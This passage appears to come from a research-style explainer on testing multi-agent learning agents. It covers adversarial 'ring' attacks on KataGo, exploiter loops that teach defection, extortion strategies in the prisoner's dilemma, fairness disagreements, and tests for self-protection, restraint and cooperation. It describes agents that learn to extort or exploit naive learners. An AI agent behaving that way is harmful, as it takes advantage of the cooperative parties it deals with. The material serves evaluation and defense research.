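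Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with small changes in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players handle these variations easily, but KataGo's defenses against one variation did not carry over to others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because training against an equally strong opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

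They suggest training against many more attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. They also suggest methods that keep a population of strategies, such as policy-space response oracles, but did not test these in Go.

### Why the loop can teach defection

An exploiter's payoff is a poor measure of an agent's weakness when both players can gain. A new exploiter trained against tit-for-tat learns to cooperate and earns 3 a round, 2 more than the mutual-defection payoff. But the tit-for-tat player also earns 3, so the exploiter has taken nothing from it. Training agents to keep exploiters' payoffs low would penalize this cooperation. The best agent by that measure would always defect, since no exploiter can earn more than 1 against it.

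Rewarding the agent for its own payoff doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the loop starts with an agent that always cooperates. The exploiter learns to defect, earning 5 while the agent earns 0. The agent then trains against a pool containing this exploiter and a copy of its old self. Defecting is the best reply to both, earning 1 against the exploiter and 5 against the copy, so the agent learns to always defect. The next exploiter's best reply is also to defect, and the loop ends with an agent whose exploitability is zero.

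Khan and colleagues make the same point about methods that repeatedly train best replies to mixtures of past opponents. These methods can find a good equilibrium in a competitive game, but when the players' interests only partly conflict, many equilibria are among the worst outcomes for everyone.

The result would change if the pool contained players that return cooperation, because defecting against them lowers the agent's reward. But an exploiter gains little by returning cooperation when its target never responds to what it does. It needs to return some cooperation only if the target adapts during the game. The frozen agent that Weis and colleagues used did adapt this way, and the exploiter still learned to extort it.

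Training against exploiters doesn't stop an agent from exploiting others either. Later in the training of their agent, DUOS, Lee and colleagues added opponents trained to exploit it, but DUOS still took advantage of naive learners.

### Flexible and stubborn bargainers

Low exploitability can also conflict with cooperation when players disagree about which outcome is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem with a game in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert:

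| | Column player chooses Bach | Column player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach maximizes the total payoff, while Stravinsky maximizes the worse-off player's payoff. Each player can therefore defend its favorite outcome with a reasonable principle.

Stastny and colleagues followed Lerer and Peysakhovich's design and built agents with one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. They tested the agents in a version of the Coin Game with a similar conflict. A score of 1 meant the players had reached the best outcome by at least one of two standards of fairness, and 0 meant cooperation had failed. Two agents that tried to maximize the total payoff scored 0.82. When one instead penalized inequality, the score fell to 0.12. Agents sometimes mistook a different standard of fairness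 for defection and punished it.

The score rose to 0.69 when the agent that maximized the total met a flexible partner, which accepted either standard. Before punishing, a flexible agent checks whether the other player is following a different standard and, if so, may switch to it. But this lets a partner that refuses to switch get its preferred standard every time. In the concert game, a flexible row player gets 2 instead of 4 against a column player that accepts only Stravinsky.

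Stubbornness protects a player against such a partner, but two stubborn players both do worse than they could. Suppose the row player follows a policy that is in equilibrium with a partner who agrees to Bach, and the column player follows one that is in equilibrium with a partner who agrees to Stravinsky. The column player can't average more than 1, because then a partner who had agreed to Bach would have gained by switching to the column player's policy, and the agreement wouldn't have been an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the row player can't average more than 2. If they took turns between the concerts instead, the row player would average 3 and the column player 1.5.

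Stastny and colleagues conclude that no policy can avoid this trade-off. If the row player's policy gave a stubborn column player more than 1, a partner who had agreed to Bach would earn more by becoming stubborn.

The trade-off is less of a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players have identical roles and an equal split is the obvious agreement. Compared with 3 each, an extortioner's demand for 3.73 against 1.91 lowers both the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff. No impartial standard of fairness would rank it higher, so an agent can refuse it without rejecting a reasonable principle. In a negotiation between players with different roles, a hard bargainer may look much like an extortioner.

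### Three measurements

A test of a finished agent therefore has to cover more than its exploitability. Three measurements address self-protection, restraint and cooperation:

- **Exploiter test:** Train a new exploiter against the frozen agent. Compare the agent's payoff with what it could have secured alone, and record how the two players divide any gains.
- **Cooperator test:** Pair the agent with a player that always cooperates. Compare that player's payoff with what it would get from another cooperator.
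- **Partner test:** Pair the agent with cooperative players that it never met in training, and record both players' payoffs.

The table shows how three fixed strategies do on these tests, with the tested agent's payoff first. The extortioner is the running example with a factor of 3. The partner test averages the results against tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and the generous strategy. These averages are for play without mistakes, with all three partners cooperating in the first round. Tit-for-tat also cooperates in the first round when it is the tested agent.

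| Tested agent | Exploiter test | Cooperator test | Partner test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 2.08, 0.73 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Extortioner | 3.73, 1.91 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.95, 1.32 |

None of the three agents scores below 1 in the exploiter test, so a developer who checked only for losses would approve them all. The agents differ in the cooperator test, where the cooperator's score is compared with the 3 points it could have earned from another cooperator. It loses all 3 points against always defecting, 1.09 against extortion, and none against tit-for-tat.

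In the partner test, the two aggressive players, the extortioner and the one that always defects, each get about a point less per round than tit-for-tat, and their partners get even less. But tit-for-tat's perfect result depends on neither player making mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players each occasionally make the wrong move by accident, their long-run average falls to 2.25 points per round, so a realistic test should include errors.

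The exploiter test also misses weaknesses that an opponent can't profit from. An exploiter trained only to maximize its own payoff learns to cooperate with the generous strategy, and both players get 3. But a player that keeps defecting would reduce the generous player's payoff to 0.69. The tester should therefore also train an attacker that is rewarded for lowering the agent's payoff.

Like the regret guarantees discussed earlier, a payoff above 1 doesn't rule out extortion, so the tester also has to record the split.

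For a memory-one agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the tester can calculate the best reply exactly. For a large neural network, the tester has to train exploiters, and if they find no weakness, the search may simply have been too limited. M-FOS, for example, gained a large advantage over LOLA with one optimizer but none with another. Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge a defense by how much computing power a successful attack requires. To make one adversary explore more widely, they started it from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack.

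Testing a frozen copy is also not enough if the agent will keep learning after deployment, because the way it updates may be exploitable. The exploiter has to play against the agent while it learns, starting with a fresh copy of the agent each time.

### What counts as a loss?

The results depend on what the tester compares the payoffs with. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked at agents that can pay each other to change their behavior. His master's thesis measures exploitation as

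$$e=\max(0,\;G_{\text{alone}}-G_{\text{paid}})$$

Here $G_{\text{paid}}$ is the total reward of an agent that accepts payments, including those payments, and $G_{\text{alone}}$ is its total reward when the agents learn independently and no one can pay.

In the test game, one player has to pull a lever, which loses it 1, so that the other can leave through a door and collect 1.1. Without payments, both learners stayed put and earned 0. When they could pay each other, one used payments to get the other to pull the lever, then stopped paying, and the other kept pulling. An unpaid lever puller gets −1, so its exploitation is 1. This is an exploited update, not extortion, because a player giving its best reply would have stopped pulling.

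Chelărescu then gave the agents an extra action that rejects incoming payments. This stopped both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents again stayed where they were. Only a payment between 1 and 1.1 would have made both players better off, so there was little room for a bargain. The sender also lost any payment the other player rejected, which may have discouraged offers.

Rejecting payments doesn't help an agent that pays too much. In Cleanup, a river-and-orchard game like CleanUp-lite, the agent that paid for cleaning ended with −60 and the cleaner with +100. Agents that learned independently earned about 5 each.

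The metric also depends on how well the independent learners do. When Chelărescu raised the reward at the door from 1.1 to 10, both learners went to the door and got −1 each, although they could have had 0 by staying put. Measured against that result, an agent that pulls the lever without being paid and gets −1 has lost nothing. A safer benchmark is the reward the agent could have secured alone, rather than the reward another learning algorithm earned.

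### Detecting extortion in recorded games

A tester who can't see an agent's policy may still have a record of its games. Knight and colleagues use such a record to estimate how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They then look for the closest match to the extortion formula. With the usual payoffs, a player is an exact extortioner if

$$p_4=0,\qquad p_1=\frac{1+2(p_2+p_3)}{3},\qquad p_2+p_3<1$$

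The running example fits, since $p_2+p_3$ is 10/13 and the formula gives $p_1=11/13$. Real records rarely fit exactly, so the method finds the values of φ and χ that bring the formula closest to the estimated probabilities. It then adds up the squares of the four remaining differences. A small total error together with a χ above 1 suggests extortion. Applied to four known strategies, the calculation gives:

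| Strategy | Total squared error | Fitted χ | Does it look like extortion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.24 | 0.06 | No |
| Always defect | 0.06 | −2.89 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | No |
| Extortioner | 0 | 3 | Yes |

Both χ and the error matter, because tit-for-tat and always defecting also have small errors. Even a short record can be informative. In one 20-round example, an extortioner with a factor of 2 played someone who alternated between cooperating and defecting. The extortioner's estimated probabilities of cooperating were (1, 0.2, 0.375, 0), and the true ones were (0.89, 0.5, 0.33, 0). The fit gives a χ of 1.94, close to the true factor of 2, and an error of 0.04.

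The method is less accurate when the victim has given in completely and never defects, because the record then has no examples of how the extortioner responds to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. For the running example against an unconditional cooperator, this raises the error from 0 to 0.41, mainly because it assumes that the extortioner would often cooperate after mutual defection. A tester can avoid the problem by having the co-player defect occasionally.

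Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 204 strategies, in which each pair played 60 matches of 2,000 rounds:

| Strategy | Rank by average payoff | Average payoff per round | Share of matches in which it outscored its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Extortioner with a factor of 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

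Outscoring opponents is a poor guide to success. A high average payoff isn't evidence of restraint either, because the best strategies cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Machine-learning methods had produced several of these strategies by maximizing payoff. A tester who looked only at average payoffs would have preferred the best strategies to tit-for-tat.

### Partners from outside the training run

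The partner test is meaningful only if the partners are unfamiliar, because agents that train together can develop habits that work only within their group. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, tests for this. Developers train their agents in a game, then place them in the same game with background players they have never met. Since the rules stay the same, the test measures how well agents cope with new players rather than new surroundings.

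Some of Melting Pot's background players cooperate only if other players do, and some take whatever they can. Melting Pot therefore covers much of the partner test and part of the exploiter test, although its background players don't learn to attack the agent being tested. But the score is the average reward of the tested agents only, so an agent can raise its score by exploiting a naive cooperator. To test restraint as well, the developer would have to report the background players' rewards.

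Khan and colleagues took their harder version of the prisoner's dilemma from this collection, but used naive learners and other shaping agents as opponents. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how the agents would treat unfamiliar cooperative players.

### Defenses aimed at opponent shaping

Defenses specifically against opponent shaping appear to be rare, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a case study in multi-agent security. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, starting out less cooperative did not protect the learners.

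Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program could defend itself by updating while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. Updating during play is riskier against a shaper, which gains by steering its target's updates. An agent could limit how much any one co-player influences its updates, but learning more slowly may also make it easier to exploit before it adapts.

A developer could also extend the exploiter loop from policies to learning rules. In each round, the developer would train a shaper against many fresh copies of the learner, then adjust the learning rule so that the copies lose less. This would take a lot of compute, since the language-model shaper needed long training against just one learner. The developer would also have to run the cooperator and partner tests after each round, because a learning rule that quickly settles on always defecting would stop the losses too.
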